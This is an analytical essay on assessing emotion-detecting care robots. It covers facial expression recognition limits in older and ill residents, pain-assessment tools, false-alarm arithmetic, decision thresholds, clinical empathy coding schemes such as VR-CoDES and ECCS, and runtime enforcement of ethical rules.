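*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence and concluded that an observer cannot reliably infer a person's emotion from the face alone. It largely rejected the view, assumed for decades by many scientists and technology companies, that each basic emotion has its own facial expression. People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance, but they also show anger in many other ways, and a scowl often means something else. In one study the review cites, only 8 of 55 fighters who had just won a match produced the kind of smile that psychologists associate with genuine joy, and all eight did so while interacting with someone.

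More recent work supports their conclusion. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (Kim, Bian and Krumhuber, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which more than 75 per cent of spontaneous expressions did not match the textbook pattern. People typically identify 15 to 65 per cent of spontaneous expressions correctly, and software 50 to 70 per cent. Since software does at least as well as people, better software may not solve the problem.

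People can feel unsafe without showing it on their faces. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) analysed the faces of 24 people during the most uncomfortable part of an experiment, when the car drove dynamically and a pedestrian crossed its path. The software classified 15 of them as neutral throughout. The researchers checked the recordings and found no visible reaction that it had missed. A resident may likewise sit still and frightened in a moving hoist, and software that read her face perfectly would still classify it as neutral.

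Faces carry some information about emotion. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions, describes 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. But the link between a single movement and a feeling can be weak. In *More than just smiling*, people were 28 per cent more likely to raise their cheeks in amusement than across a set of 22 positive emotions, which the researchers class as a small effect. A robot can use facial movements to raise or lower its estimate of distress somewhat, but it should treat them as one clue among several.

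### Age, illness and culture

Care robots serve people who are harder to read than the people their software is usually trained on. Wang compared five models on 2,052 photographs of 171 adults. Every model was 11.7 to 15.2 points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31. Human raters were also less accurate on the older faces, but by only 8.6 points.

The type of error depended on the training data. Two models trained on a collection called AffectNet recognised more than 90 per cent of young adults' neutral faces as neutral, but only about 30 per cent of older adults'. They labelled most of the remaining older faces as sad or angry. In a care home, they might repeatedly report distress in residents who were resting. Three models trained on another collection, RAF-DB, had more trouble recognising fear, disgust and anger in older people, so they would be more likely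 to miss a resident's fear.

Wang then retrained only the last layer of each model, using photographs of 36 older people. This reduced the age gap to about four points or less, whereas retraining on young faces left gaps of 11 to 21 points. The remedy requires little data and retraining, but Wang tested it on posed photographs from the same collection. A robot with a larger, newer model might do better without this retraining, but a buyer would need results for older users to know.

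Such results are scarce. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025) covers 31 studies, and according to Wang, only 6 of them examined the effect of age. Kim and colleagues list 25 databases of spontaneous expressions. The highest upper age limit given for any of them is 70, and many care home residents are older.

Illness can reduce expression further. *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease* reports that up to 92 per cent of people with Parkinson's disease have hypomimia, or reduced facial movement. Cannavacciuolo, Paparella and colleagues (2023), in *Facial emotion expressivity in patients with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease*, showed 15 neurologists pictures of posed expressions by patients and healthy people. The neurologists identified 34 per cent of expressions by people with hypomimia and 48 per cent of those by people without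 it, though they had averaged more than 80 per cent on a standard test with actors' faces. They were just as confident about the patients as about the healthy people, so their confidence could not be used to detect the extra errors.

*Stigma and social symptoms in Parkinson's disease* describes how observers often take a person with a masked face, which the disease has made less expressive, to be cold or depressed. Software trained on such judgements could raise alarms about a contented man. Software that reads a still face as neutral could miss that a man is afraid. Designers could tell the robot that a user has Parkinson's disease and make it rely more on the user's words, though the disease can affect speech too.

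Culture is another source of error. Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, while Western textbooks label it fear. People in several large countries pose anger, fear and surprise in fairly similar ways, but posed expressions differ from spontaneous ones. An accuracy figure averaged over mostly young volunteers from one country is therefore weak evidence of how well a robot will read the expressions of an 85-year-old who grew up in another.

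### Pain in people who cannot describe it

Clinicians already face a version of this problem, because many people with dementia cannot say that they are in pain. On one widely used scale, Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD), an observer scores breathing, negative vocal sounds, facial expression, body language and consolability from 0 to 2 each. A total of 2 or more out of 10 indicates pain. Consolability means how readily the person responds to comfort, so the observer may have to offer some comfort to score it.

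*Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia* reviews twelve studies of PAINAD. Agreement between observers was good, with reliability between 0.79 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But the review found inadequate evidence that PAINAD works across cultures or detects changes in a person's pain.

PainChek, a smartphone and tablet application, automates part of pain assessment. It scans the face for three seconds and looks for nine signs of pain. A person then answers yes or no to 33 further items about voice, movement, behaviour, activity and the body. A robot that copied only the facial scan would leave out most of the assessment.

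*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) studied 63 patients with dementia in London. The correlation between PainChek and PAINAD scores was 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after movement. Movement can make pain easier to see, so a robot's observations may be most informative when it is helping someone stand up or dress.

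When two people used PainChek on the same resting patients, they put the pain in the same category 78 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.15. Most patients scored "no pain", so by the formula for kappa, chance alone would have produced about 74 per cent agreement. Another statistic, less sensitive to such lopsided results, was 0.76. A manufacturer could quote whichever figure sounded best, so an assessor should ask for the full table of ratings.

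Sensitivity and specificity would be more useful to a robot's designers. Sensitivity is the share of people in pain whom a tool detects, and specificity is the share of people without pain whom it correctly identifies as pain-free. Calculating either requires knowing who is really in pain, and the two tools produced very different results. At rest, PAINAD indicated pain in 40 per cent of patients, while only 14 per cent of PainChek assessments indicated at least "mild" pain.

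Those totals limit how accurate either tool can be if the other is right. If PAINAD is right, PainChek's sensitivity at that cut-off was at most about 35 per cent (14/40). If PainChek is right, PAINAD's specificity was at most about 70 per cent. These limits are approximate because the two percentages come from slightly different sets of assessments, and a different cut-off would change them.

In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025) compared the application with another observational scale in 103 American nursing-home residents. Agreement was 92.7 per cent for no pain, 69.1 per cent for mild pain, 75 per cent for moderate pain and 83.3 per cent for severe pain. Two of the five authors work for PainChek's maker. The results suggest that such a tool is better at distinguishing severe pain from no pain than at recognising mild pain, when early help might prevent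 something worse.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with good sensitivity and specificity can produce mostly false alarms if distress is rare. In an invented example, a robot checks one resident every five minutes for 12 hours, or 144 times a day. She is distressed during 2 per cent of these checks. The detector has a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, which is generous given the evidence above.

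| Invented example, windows per day | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 2.45 | 0.43 | 2.88 |
| Not distressed | 14.11 | 127.01 | 141.12 |
| Total | 16.56 | 127.44 | 144 |

The robot raises about 2.4 true alarms and 14 false ones each day. The probability that an alarm is right is therefore

*2.45 ÷ 16.56 ≈ 0.15, or 15 per cent.*

The false alarms come from the large number of calm windows. For half of the alarms to be right, the designers would have to raise the specificity to about 98.3 per cent. If the unchanged detector monitored a man who was distressed in 20 per cent of windows, 68 per cent of its alarms would be right. A manufacturer's test with equal numbers of distressed and calm people would make the detector look much better than it is in ordinary use.

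Waiting for a second alarm probably wouldn't solve the problem, because the detector's errors in successive windows are unlikely to be independent. If the software mistakes the resident's resting face for sadness at ten o'clock, it will probably make the same mistake at five past. If the errors were independent and she stayed in the same state, two alarms in a row would raise the probability of distress to about 60 per cent.

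### When a weak signal justifies a response

An alarm that is right 15 per cent of the time can still be useful, depending on what the robot does next. Let *p* be the probability that the person is distressed. If the robot acts, it risks the cost of a false alarm, with an expected value of (1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm). If it does nothing, it risks the cost of a miss, with an expected value of *p* × *C*(miss). Acting has the lower expected cost when

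*p > C(false alarm) ÷ [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].*

The next table applies this rule to the 15 per cent alarm. The costs are invented, and they have no unit because only their ratio matters.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act if *p* exceeds | With *p* at 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "Are you all right?" | 1 | 20 | 5 per cent | Ask |
| Send a carer a message | 5 | 20 | 20 per cent | Wait |
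| Start a video call without asking | 20 | 20 | 50 per cent | Do not call |

The same alarm justifies a gentle question but not a video call that might show the resident half dressed. Opening the curtains on an undressed woman because she seems highly distressed also needs much stronger evidence than asking her a question. An intrusive act can still be right when a miss would be disastrous. If a miss scored 1,000 on this scale, the threshold for the video call would fall to about 2 per cent.

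A single threshold for "user distressed" is poor design, because a rule about asking the user a question and a rule about calling someone need different thresholds. The rule language of Getir Yaman and colleagues already allows separate thresholds, because designers can compare a numerical reading with a named constant set to suit a particular user. A woman who hates interruptions could have a higher threshold for questions than her neighbour.

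The formula compares one response with doing nothing, so it can't show whether that response is the best available. If a message to a carer would help as much as a video call, the robot should send the message, however high *p* is. Someone also has to decide how harmful each outcome is, and a care home's manager may consider an interruption less harmful than the resident does.

The robot also needs a realistic value for *p*. A model's confidence score is not necessarily the probability that a person is distressed. In Wang's study, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy for the three RAF-DB models was 10 to 20 points on young faces and 18 to 33 points on older ones. A home could estimate *p* better by recording a sample of alarms and checking how many were right. It would also have to check some quiet periods for distress the robot had missed.

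### Asking, calling a human and watching less

Asking a resident whether she is all right takes little effort and provides new evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70 per cent of distressed residents say they are not all right or fail to answer, and that 10 per cent of calm residents do the same because they are dozing or mishear. If a resident says she is not all right or does not answer after an alarm, the probability of distress rises from 15 to about 55 per cent, which is enough to send a carer a message. If she says she is fine, it falls to between 5 and 6 per cent.

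That is still just above the threshold for asking, so a robot that applied the formula mechanically would ask again at once. The formula should not treat the burden of a question as fixed, because a second question is more annoying than the first, and 14 needless questions a day would exhaust most people's patience. Designers need to limit repeated questions, and the robot should accept "I'm fine" for a reasonable time unless something changes.

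Asking first also reduces the number of messages staff receive. In a home with 30 residents like the one in the example, sending every alarm straight to a carer would produce about 500 messages in 12 hours, or one every minute and a half. If the robots asked first and passed on only the worrying replies, carers would receive about 94 messages, and just over half would be correct. But because some distressed people say they are fine, the robots would report only about 60 per cent of the distressed windows, compared with 85 per cent if they passed on every alarm.

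This filter does not work for someone who cannot answer, because it would let every alarm through. Carers who know the resident could decide in advance which signs matter for her, such as a particular cry or a refusal to eat. The robot might also offer something that usually comforts her, such as familiar music, and call a carer if she does not settle. This borrows from PAINAD's consolability item, which some critics find hard to interpret. Offering comfort would be a poor way to deal with pain, since music might quieten her without treating the cause.

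These calculations assume that the robot observes the resident for 12 hours a day. Its camera and microphone would pick up her phone calls, her visitors and the times when she is undressed. Defining a sensed condition as a value that must always be available encourages designers to measure it continuously. Stacchio and colleagues reduce the exposure by sending only selected, averaged readings to the server and keeping the rest on the local machine. This limits who can see the data, but the system still observes the person, and legal limits on emotion recognition may still apply.

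The robot could instead look for distress only during tasks that are likely to cause it. Suppose it observes the resident for 30 minutes a day while it helps her dress and move about, and she is distressed in 20 per cent of those windows. With the same detector, it would check 6 windows instead of 144. It would raise about one true alarm every day and one false alarm every two days, so 68 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Observing her less would make the alarms more reliable and protect her privacy.

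It would also miss any distress during the rest of the day. A resident who can use a call button may prefer that risk to constant observation. One who cannot has more to gain from monitoring but may be unable to consent to it, in which case her family and carers would have to judge what she would have wanted.

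## What counts as an adequate response: clinical communication standards

A robot that detects an emotional cue has to respond to it, but "respond with empathy" is no easier to check than "treat residents with compassion". Medical and nursing schools face a similar problem when they examine students, so they teach behaviours that an examiner can see or hear. Researchers have developed coding systems to record whether clinicians use these behaviours.

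### What clinicians learn to do after a cue

NURSE stands for five kinds of statement: naming the emotion, showing understanding, showing respect, offering support and exploring further. VitalTalk, which trains clinicians, gives "It sounds like you are frustrated" as its example of naming in *NURSE statements for articulating empathy*. It advises clinicians to slightly understate the emotion they name and not to suggest that they understand everything. Queensland Health's *N.U.R.S.E* warns against reassuring the patient too early.

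SPIKES is a six-step protocol for breaking bad news, and its fifth step deals with emotion. As *Giving Patients Bad News* (Baile, 2000) describes it, the doctor observes the patient's emotion, silently names it and works out the reason for it. After giving the patient a brief time to express feelings, the doctor says something that connects the emotion with its reason. A doctor who is unsure what the patient feels, or why, should ask.

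The Calgary-Cambridge guide covers a whole consultation in 71 points, one of which is to pick up and respond to cues such as distress (Bradford VTS's *Calgary-Cambridge Model*). *Calgary Cambridge* adds that clinicians should check cues with the patient, and that silence, repetition and paraphrase help people to talk. Checking is especially useful for a robot, because many of the cues it detects may be false alarms.

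These frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" and "a brief period", which a trained person can interpret. Assessing a robot requires definitions that two people would apply in the same way.

### The Verona coding definitions

The Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequences (VR-CoDES) are a system for coding what a patient expresses and the clinician's immediate response. *Coding patient emotional cues and concerns in medical consultations* (Zimmermann, Del Piccolo and colleagues, 2011) defines a concern as a clear statement of a current or recent unpleasant emotion, and a cue as a hint of one. There are seven kinds of cue, including vague words, metaphors, remarks about sleep or energy, repetition, and sighing or crying. Coders also note whether the patient raised the cue or concern or the clinician drew it out.

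Coders decide whether the response refers explicitly to the cue or concern, and whether it gives the patient space to say more or reduces that space. *Development of the Verona coding definitions of emotional sequences* (Del Piccolo, de Haes and colleagues, 2011) divides the resulting combinations into 17 categories. The examples in the table come from *The use of supportive communication when responding to older people’s emotional distress* (Hafskjold, Sundling and colleagues, 2017).

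| | Gives space | Reduces space |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the cue or concern | "That is troubling" | "Oh, no, this job is not so bad"; referring the person to someone else |
| Does not refer to it | "Mm"; "I understand"; silence | "Well then"; overlooking the remark |

Hafskjold and colleagues studied home care, which is closer to a care robot's work than a hospital consultation is. They recorded 196 visits in Norway by 33 nurses and nursing assistants to 48 older people and found 635 expressions of distress. Of these, 90 per cent were cues, so a robot that reacted only to plainly stated emotions would miss most of them.

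Staff gave space for the emotion in 48 per cent of their responses, usually by saying something like "Mm" or "Right", and ignored or blocked it in about 20 per cent. By the paper's counts, only 26 of 638 responses (4 per cent) referred explicitly to the emotion. (The discussion gives 8 per cent, which matches the counts only as a share of the responses that gave space for emotion.) A rule requiring a robot to name the emotion every time would therefore demand something experienced staff rarely do.

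Staff also focused on the emotion less often when the older person raised it unprompted (39 per cent) than when staff had drawn it out (54 per cent). A test in which the robot always asks "How are you feeling?" first would leave out unprompted emotions, which are the harder case.

### The Empathic Communication Coding System

Carma Bylund and Greg Makoul developed the Empathic Communication Coding System (ECCS) for primary care. The coder first looks for an "empathic opportunity", which can be a statement of emotion, challenge or progress. Progress is the main category that VR-CoDES doesn't cover. A resident who says she managed the stairs today has given the robot an opportunity, even though she isn't distressed.

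The coder then ranks the response using the levels below, which follow *A meta-narrative review of coding tools for healthcare interactions*. The replies are invented and answer a resident who says her knee hurts too much to exercise.

| Level | Name | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Denial of the patient's perspective | "Let's do ten more." |
| 1 | Perfunctory recognition | An automatic "OK" while the video plays on |
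| 2 | Implicit recognition | "You can mention that at your next appointment." |
| 3 | Acknowledgement | "Is your knee worse when you bend it?" |
| 4 | Confirmation | "That sounds painful. It makes sense to stop." |
| 5 | Shared feeling or experience | "My knees hurt too." |

Researchers do not all use the same scale. *Is Sociodemographic Status Associated with Empathic Communication and Decision Quality* numbers the levels from 0 to 6, so a manufacturer that reports a score of 4 would also have to say which version its coders used.

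*Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* (Shetty, Gregor and colleagues, 2026) adapts the system to written messages between patients and family doctors' practices in Pennsylvania. It omits the perfunctory level, which depends on non-verbal behaviour. Of 1,100 patient messages, 576 contained an empathic opportunity. Clinicians sent 483 replies to these, and 68 per cent were acknowledgements. Only 13 per cent reached confirmation or shared feeling, the levels that Shetty and colleagues counted as expressing empathy.

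An acknowledgement can be entirely practical. One clinician's question about whether a painful cyst looked less inflamed received this code. A robot could therefore reach level 3 by asking a sensible question without expressing warmth, which may be enough when someone mentions a sore knee but not when they are grieving.

Scores based on words can also miss help that takes another form. Shetty and colleagues checked 30 of the messages that had received no direct reply and found that clinicians had acted on the problem in 7 cases, for example by telephoning or refilling a prescription. Similarly, a transcript would not show that a robot had helped by stopping the exercise video without speaking.

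### Training coders and measuring their agreement

According to *Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequence (VR-CoDES)*, from the International Association for Communication in Healthcare (EACH), coders need one full day of training, or can work through an exercise book and then have supervision. EACH's manual explains how to divide talk into units (EACH's *VR-CoDES*). The main unit is the expression of distress together with the response that follows it, and one turn of speech can contain two responses with different codes.

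EACH's *Système de codage de communication empathique* states that "specific training is not needed" for ECCS. That seems optimistic, because Shetty and colleagues' two coders worked through 500 patient messages in rounds, settling disagreements and refining the definitions, before they tested their agreement on another 100.

Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

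*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose two coders sort 100 robot replies into those that give space and those that reduce it. Both choose "gives" for 40 replies and "reduces" for another 40, so their observed agreement is 0.8. They disagree about the other 20, and each coder chooses "gives" for 10 of them. Each coder has used each label 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

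Suppose the robot nearly always gives space, making the results as lopsided as PainChek's. The coders agree on "gives" for 78 replies and on "reduces" for only 2, and they disagree on the other 20, split as before. They still agree on 80 replies, but each has used "gives" 88 times, so chance agreement is 0.88² + 0.12², or about 0.79. Kappa falls to 0.05. The coders have shown almost no ability to agree on which replies are bad, and those are the replies an assessor most needs to find. The sample for a reliability check should therefore include plenty of deliberately poor replies.

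The published figures are mostly good, though some come from small samples.

| What the coders judged | Source | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Cues and concerns in 20 psychiatric consultations | Zimmermann and colleagues | 0.70 |
| Responses in 20 psychiatric consultations | Del Piccolo and colleagues | 0.90 |
| Expressions of distress in home care | Hafskjold and colleagues | 0.74 |
| Whether 31 home-care responses gave or reduced space | Hafskjold and colleagues | 0.75 |
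| Empathic opportunities in messages | Shetty and colleagues | 0.77 |
| Level of the clinicians' replies | Shetty and colleagues | 0.91 |

Agreement between coders depends heavily on what they judge. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts rate 200 text conversations using four other frameworks. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The experts' median kappa was 0.77 for whether the supporter gave practical advice and 0.76 for whether the supporter explored the other person's experiences, but only 0.29 for whether the reply communicated understanding. A robot's specification should therefore require a question or a restatement and avoid terms like "shows understanding".

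Kumar and colleagues also tested language models as coders. The median kappa was 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, and 0.58 among the experts. The comparison slightly favours the model, because the researchers compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings but compared the experts with one another individually. Still, a model could sort thousands of logged replies cheaply, while people check a sample and anything the transcripts leave out.

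### Coding three replies to a tired resident

A resident doing her exercises with a robot says, "I'm so tired of all this." In VR-CoDES this is a cue, because it suggests an unpleasant emotion without stating it clearly. Coders might disagree about the kind of cue, since "tired" could refer to physical energy, one of the bodily signs listed in *Patient Expression of Emotions and Neurologist Responses in First Multiple Sclerosis Consultations*, or it could be a vague word for feeling fed up. In ECCS, the remark is a statement of challenge if she means fatigue and a statement of emotion if she means frustration.

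"All this" might mean the exercises, the care home or her life. A good reply gives her a chance to say which. If she then says she doesn't want to live, the robot needs a crisis response, but she may never say so if it talks over her first remark.

The table gives the most likely codes for three replies.

| Robot's reply | VR-CoDES | ECCS |
|---|---|---|
| "You're doing great! Only five more!" | Does not refer to the cue; reduces space | Level 0, denial |
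| "You sound fed up. What is bothering you most?" | Refers to the cue; gives space | Level 3, acknowledgement |
| "You sound fed up." The robot waits five seconds, then asks, "Shall I fetch someone?" | The first sentence refers to the cue and gives space; the offer may reduce it | Level 3, acknowledgement |

The cheerful reply fails because it does not address what she said. An inattentive examiner might still pass it, because VitalTalk counts praise as a way of showing respect, and Shetty and colleagues list affirming statements and reassurance under confirmation. Designers could easily make the same mistake, since at least one set of robot rules requires encouragement when a user is tired.

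The third reply is harder to code. VR-CoDES classes referring a patient to a third party as "switching", which reduces space. That makes sense when a nurse refers a patient to avoid a difficult conversation. A robot has a better reason to fetch a person, who may be able to comfort the resident, examine her or change her exercise plan. But if the robot offers to fetch someone before she has had time to speak, she may reasonably conclude that it is getting rid of the problem.

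### Turning the result into a clause

The coded replies suggest the following rules for a robot that leads exercises. The times are illustrative, and users and carers would need to adjust them.

When the user gives an emotional cue during exercise, the robot must pause the exercise within 2 seconds and acknowledge the cue within 3 seconds of pausing. After the acknowledgement, it must not speak for 5 seconds unless the user asks for something. If the user has not answered by then, the robot must ask within the next 3 seconds whether they want to continue, stop or see someone. For 2 minutes after any emotional cue, it must not urge the user to continue, unless the user chooses to continue.

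The limits of the SLEEC language explain why there are several rules and why the ban on urging has an end time. An assessor can check the pauses and deadlines from the robot's log, but people must judge whether the robot has acknowledged the cue. Two trained coders could watch each trial separately, without knowing which version of the robot is in it. The robot would pass a trial if both judged that its first response refers to what the user said and gives her space to say more. This test uses the broad distinctions on which coders agree well, and ignores the 17 finer categories, for which Hafskjold and colleagues did not calculate kappa.

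The coders need video to interpret silence. Hafskjold and colleagues had only audio, so they could not use the code for silence that gives the patient space and had to code silence as ignoring the patient by default. Judged from audio alone, a robot that stopped, turned towards the resident and waited would fail. An actor can supply the cue, as in *How Do Medical Students Respond to Emotional Cues and Concerns*, where researchers applied VR-CoDES to students' consultations with simulated patients.

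Work with robots provides some support for the pause. *Let's make up a story*, which evaluated a storytelling robot for older adults, recommends that a robot pause the activity and listen if someone mentions a death or a worry, before it returns to happier stories. During the evaluation, a human operator watched the participants and chose the robot's responses, so the study doesn't show that a robot could recognise such moments by itself.

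### Whether the behaviour helps patients

Shetty and colleagues cite research that links empathic communication with better clinical outcomes, less anxiety, and greater satisfaction and trust. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* describes empathy as widely recognised for reducing pain and anxiety. These links do not establish that a particular sentence helps, because doctors who acknowledge distress may also listen better, explain more or spend longer with each patient.

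The evidence for specific advice can be thin. *Delivering Bad or Life-Altering News*, a review for American family doctors, gives a C grade to its recommendation to provide empathy and allow time for emotions. C is the lowest of three grades and covers advice based on consensus, usual practice or expert opinion. Hafskjold and colleagues coded some responses as emotion-focused, but they call for more research on whether older people find those responses supportive. A robot's maker therefore could not claim that residents feel better just because the robot follows the exercise rules.

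### Checklists and global ratings

The exercise rules work like a checklist, and medical schools have long experience of what checklists miss. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students complete a series of staged tasks, often with actors as patients. Examiners may tick off specific actions, give a global rating of the whole performance, or do both.

A student can earn the tick for "acknowledges emotion" on a checklist by reciting a memorised sentence in a flat voice, while an experienced nurse who silently pulls up a chair might not. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* notes that checklists often fail to capture why someone performs badly, such as a gap in knowledge or reasoning. According to *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, earlier studies found that experts' global ratings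 measured growing competence better than checklists did.

*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* reports that, among about 144 trainees, global ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on a nine-item competency scale, but only 0.19 with checklist scores. Global ratings also correlated modestly (0.27) with scores on a written knowledge test, while checklist scores did not correlate significantly with them. The checklist was the least reliable of the formats, even though its items were meant to leave less to the examiner's opinion.

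People who use global ratings argue that an expert can judge whether the parts of a performance fit together. *Are different medical school admission tests associated with the outcomes* uses a rating scale with separate five-point scores for response to the patient's feelings and needs, coherence, verbal expression and non-verbal expression. Global ratings also take less time, so an examination can include more cases and raters, which improves reliability.

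Global ratings are also open to bias, and candidates cannot learn from a low score what to change. In the echocardiography study, which tested 45 doctors on an ultrasound examination of the heart, checklists and global ratings both distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* concludes that no single method is best, though it reports growing evidence that ratings of broad areas of competence are more reliable than checklists.

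The weakness of checklists matters more for robots than for students. An examiner who hears a student acknowledge distress in one scene can reasonably expect a similar response in the next, because the student has some general understanding of people. A robot may have a script for the sentence in the test and nothing for a slightly different one. Global ratings would help expose this if raters saw many varied conversations, but a robot's appealing voice or face might sway them. An assessor could use the checklist to enforce minimum requirements and examine every case where a robot passes it but experienced carers rate the exchange as poor.

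### What researchers have coded so far

No published study of a care robot's replies seems to have used VR-CoDES or ECCS. The nearest work concerns text. In *Evaluating the Presence of Empathic Communication in ChatGPT-Produced Clinical Notes*, Bowden, Moreno and colleagues (2026) used ECCS to count empathic statements in 40 notes about invented patients, two for each of 20 cases. The notes averaged 1.3 such statements with a neutral instruction and 3.9 when the researchers asked for an empathetic tone, although the language was largely formulaic.

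One added instruction had tripled the count. But a clinical note isn't a reply to anyone, and the categories Bowden and colleagues report, such as "reflective statements", are not the usual ECCS levels. Their raters also filled in the CARE measure, which is meant for patients rating their own clinicians. In *ChatGPT as a Virtual Patient*, the chatbot supplied the empathic opportunities and the researchers coded medical students' replies.

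Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, coded chatbot replies with 13 items of their own. Eleven research assistants, who did not know that any of the text came from a machine, rated answers by ChatGPT and by doctors to 65 questions from an online forum. The chatbot's answers contained more validation of emotion, reassurance and signs of active listening than the doctors' answers, and seemed less rushed.

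Ruben and colleagues excluded answers that asked for more information, so their results cannot show whether a chatbot explores a cue, as half of the second reply to the tired resident does. They also compared the coded features with ratings by members of the public. The features explained 62 per cent of the variation in how empathic the doctors' answers seemed, but only 22 per cent for the chatbot's. These figures are imprecise, with 65 answers of each kind, but they suggest that a coding scheme that works well for doctors may be worse at predicting how people will receive a machine's words.

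### Where clinical standards do not fit robots

A doctor who follows SPIKES has information to give and a treatment plan to discuss. VitalTalk's example of a supporting statement is "I will do my best to make sure you have what you need". A robot with no power over a resident's care should not promise that. It can offer to tell a named carer that the resident wants to stop, and an assessor can check that the message arrived.

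People may also tell a robot less than they would tell a nurse. When Norwegian home-care patients raised an emotion themselves, they stated it as a clear concern in 13 of 37 cases with registered nurses, but in only 5 of 55 with nursing assistants. Hafskjold and colleagues urge caution because the numbers are small. If people are less explicit with lower-status caregivers, they may mostly hint at their concerns to a robot.

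ECCS has a more basic problem at the top of its scale. Level 5 calls for a statement of shared experience, which a robot cannot truthfully make because it has never had knee pain, lost someone or faced death. Rewarding level 5 would therefore reward lying. For robots, the scale should stop at confirmation, and any claim to a shared feeling should count as a failure. Shetty and colleagues treat mentioning other patients' experiences as confirmation, so a robot could still say that many people find these exercises hard, if that is true.

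Touch does not transfer easily to robots either. Baile suggests touching the patient's arm or holding a hand if the patient is comfortable with it. The same gesture from a robot may comfort the patient, but it is also a physical hazard. A rule could permit touch that the user has agreed to in advance, but there is little basis for requiring it.

The coding systems depend on speech, and many people with advanced dementia speak little. Hafskjold and colleagues included only people who could give informed consent, and unit managers excluded those with severe dementia. *Applying the Verona coding definitions of emotional sequences (VR-CoDES)* (2014) found that coders needed further guidance for dental patients with complex communication needs. *How are emotional distress and reassurance expressed in medical consultations* counted a non-verbal cue only if someone cried or sobbed, because some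 patients had Huntington's disease, which can cause abnormal movements that make other cues ambiguous. For a resident who cannot speak, the rules would have to specify the robot's actions, such as stopping, moving back and calling a carer who knows her.

Finally, clinicians developed these standards for time-limited encounters. The Norwegian visits lasted 17 minutes on average, while a robot may lead the same woman's exercises every morning for years. "You sound fed up. What is bothering you most?" is a good reply at first but irritating by the thirtieth time, yet coders who judge each response separately would give it the same mark every day. A carer who knew her would have changed the exercises by then. VR-CoDES already treats repetition within a conversation as a type of cue, and designers could extend this to repetition across days. If she says on three mornings in a week that she is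 tired of the exercises, the robot could offer to tell her physiotherapist, and the assessor could then check whether anyone had changed the plan.

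## Testing the built robot

A rule requiring a robot to pause an exercise has no effect until software on the robot applies it at the right moment to whatever the robot is about to do. A proof about the design does not show that the software will do this correctly, so some engineers build separate software to enforce the rules and then test it.

### Enforcing a rule while the robot runs

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* presents SLEEC@run.time, which De Sanctis and colleagues built for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. The robot leads exercises and delivers meals to patients with diabetes, and nine rules govern how it treats them. The enforcement software runs beside the robot's ordinary control software and repeats three steps:

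1. It monitors the conditions that the rules mention, turning raw readings into facts. A room at 26 degrees or more, for example, becomes "too warm".
2. It passes these facts to an executable model of the rules, which selects the clause that applies and returns the required response.
3. It translates the response into tasks and sends them to the robot, which carries them out in place of whatever it had planned.

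The rules are separate from the control software that moves the robot's arms, so someone can replace the rules while the robot is running. Calinescu and colleagues propose similar guardrails for ALMI that people could revise or temporarily override. An assessor would need a record of every such change, since the robot might no longer be following the rules it was tested with.

### The exercise rule and the meal rule

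One of the nine rules covers a patient who has stopped exercising during a training session. By default, the robot waits a minute and then shows the next exercise. The rule lists three exceptions, in order: the patient did too few repetitions, the robot has already encouraged the patient, and the exercises have caused the patient a physical problem. The software reaches an exception only if all the earlier ones are true, with the following results.

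| Patient who has stopped exercising | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Did all the repetitions | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Did too few; not yet encouraged | Encourages the patient |
| Did too few; already encouraged | Asks on its screen how the patient wants to proceed |
| Did too few; already encouraged; has a physical problem | Suspends the session, tells the patient and alerts a nurse |
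| Did too few; not yet encouraged; has a physical problem | Encourages the patient |
| Did all the repetitions; has a physical problem | Shows the next exercise after a minute |

The last two rows are a problem because a man who stops early with shoulder pain gets encouragement first, and one who finishes despite the pain gets another exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues put encouragement first so that the robot would not interrupt a session for someone who merely lacked motivation. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary software, but the rule does not define "severe".

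In Getir Yaman and colleagues' language, where the last true "unless" takes priority, the same exceptions would bring a nurse in both cases. A robot could therefore behave differently from what its designer expects if the designer checks a rule with one tool and runs it with another. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, describe another way to run such rules, in which the robot switches between versions of a task as conditions change. They write that the last true exception applies, but their formula also requires all the earlier exceptions to be true. They report no tests that would show whether the robot follows the written description or the formula.

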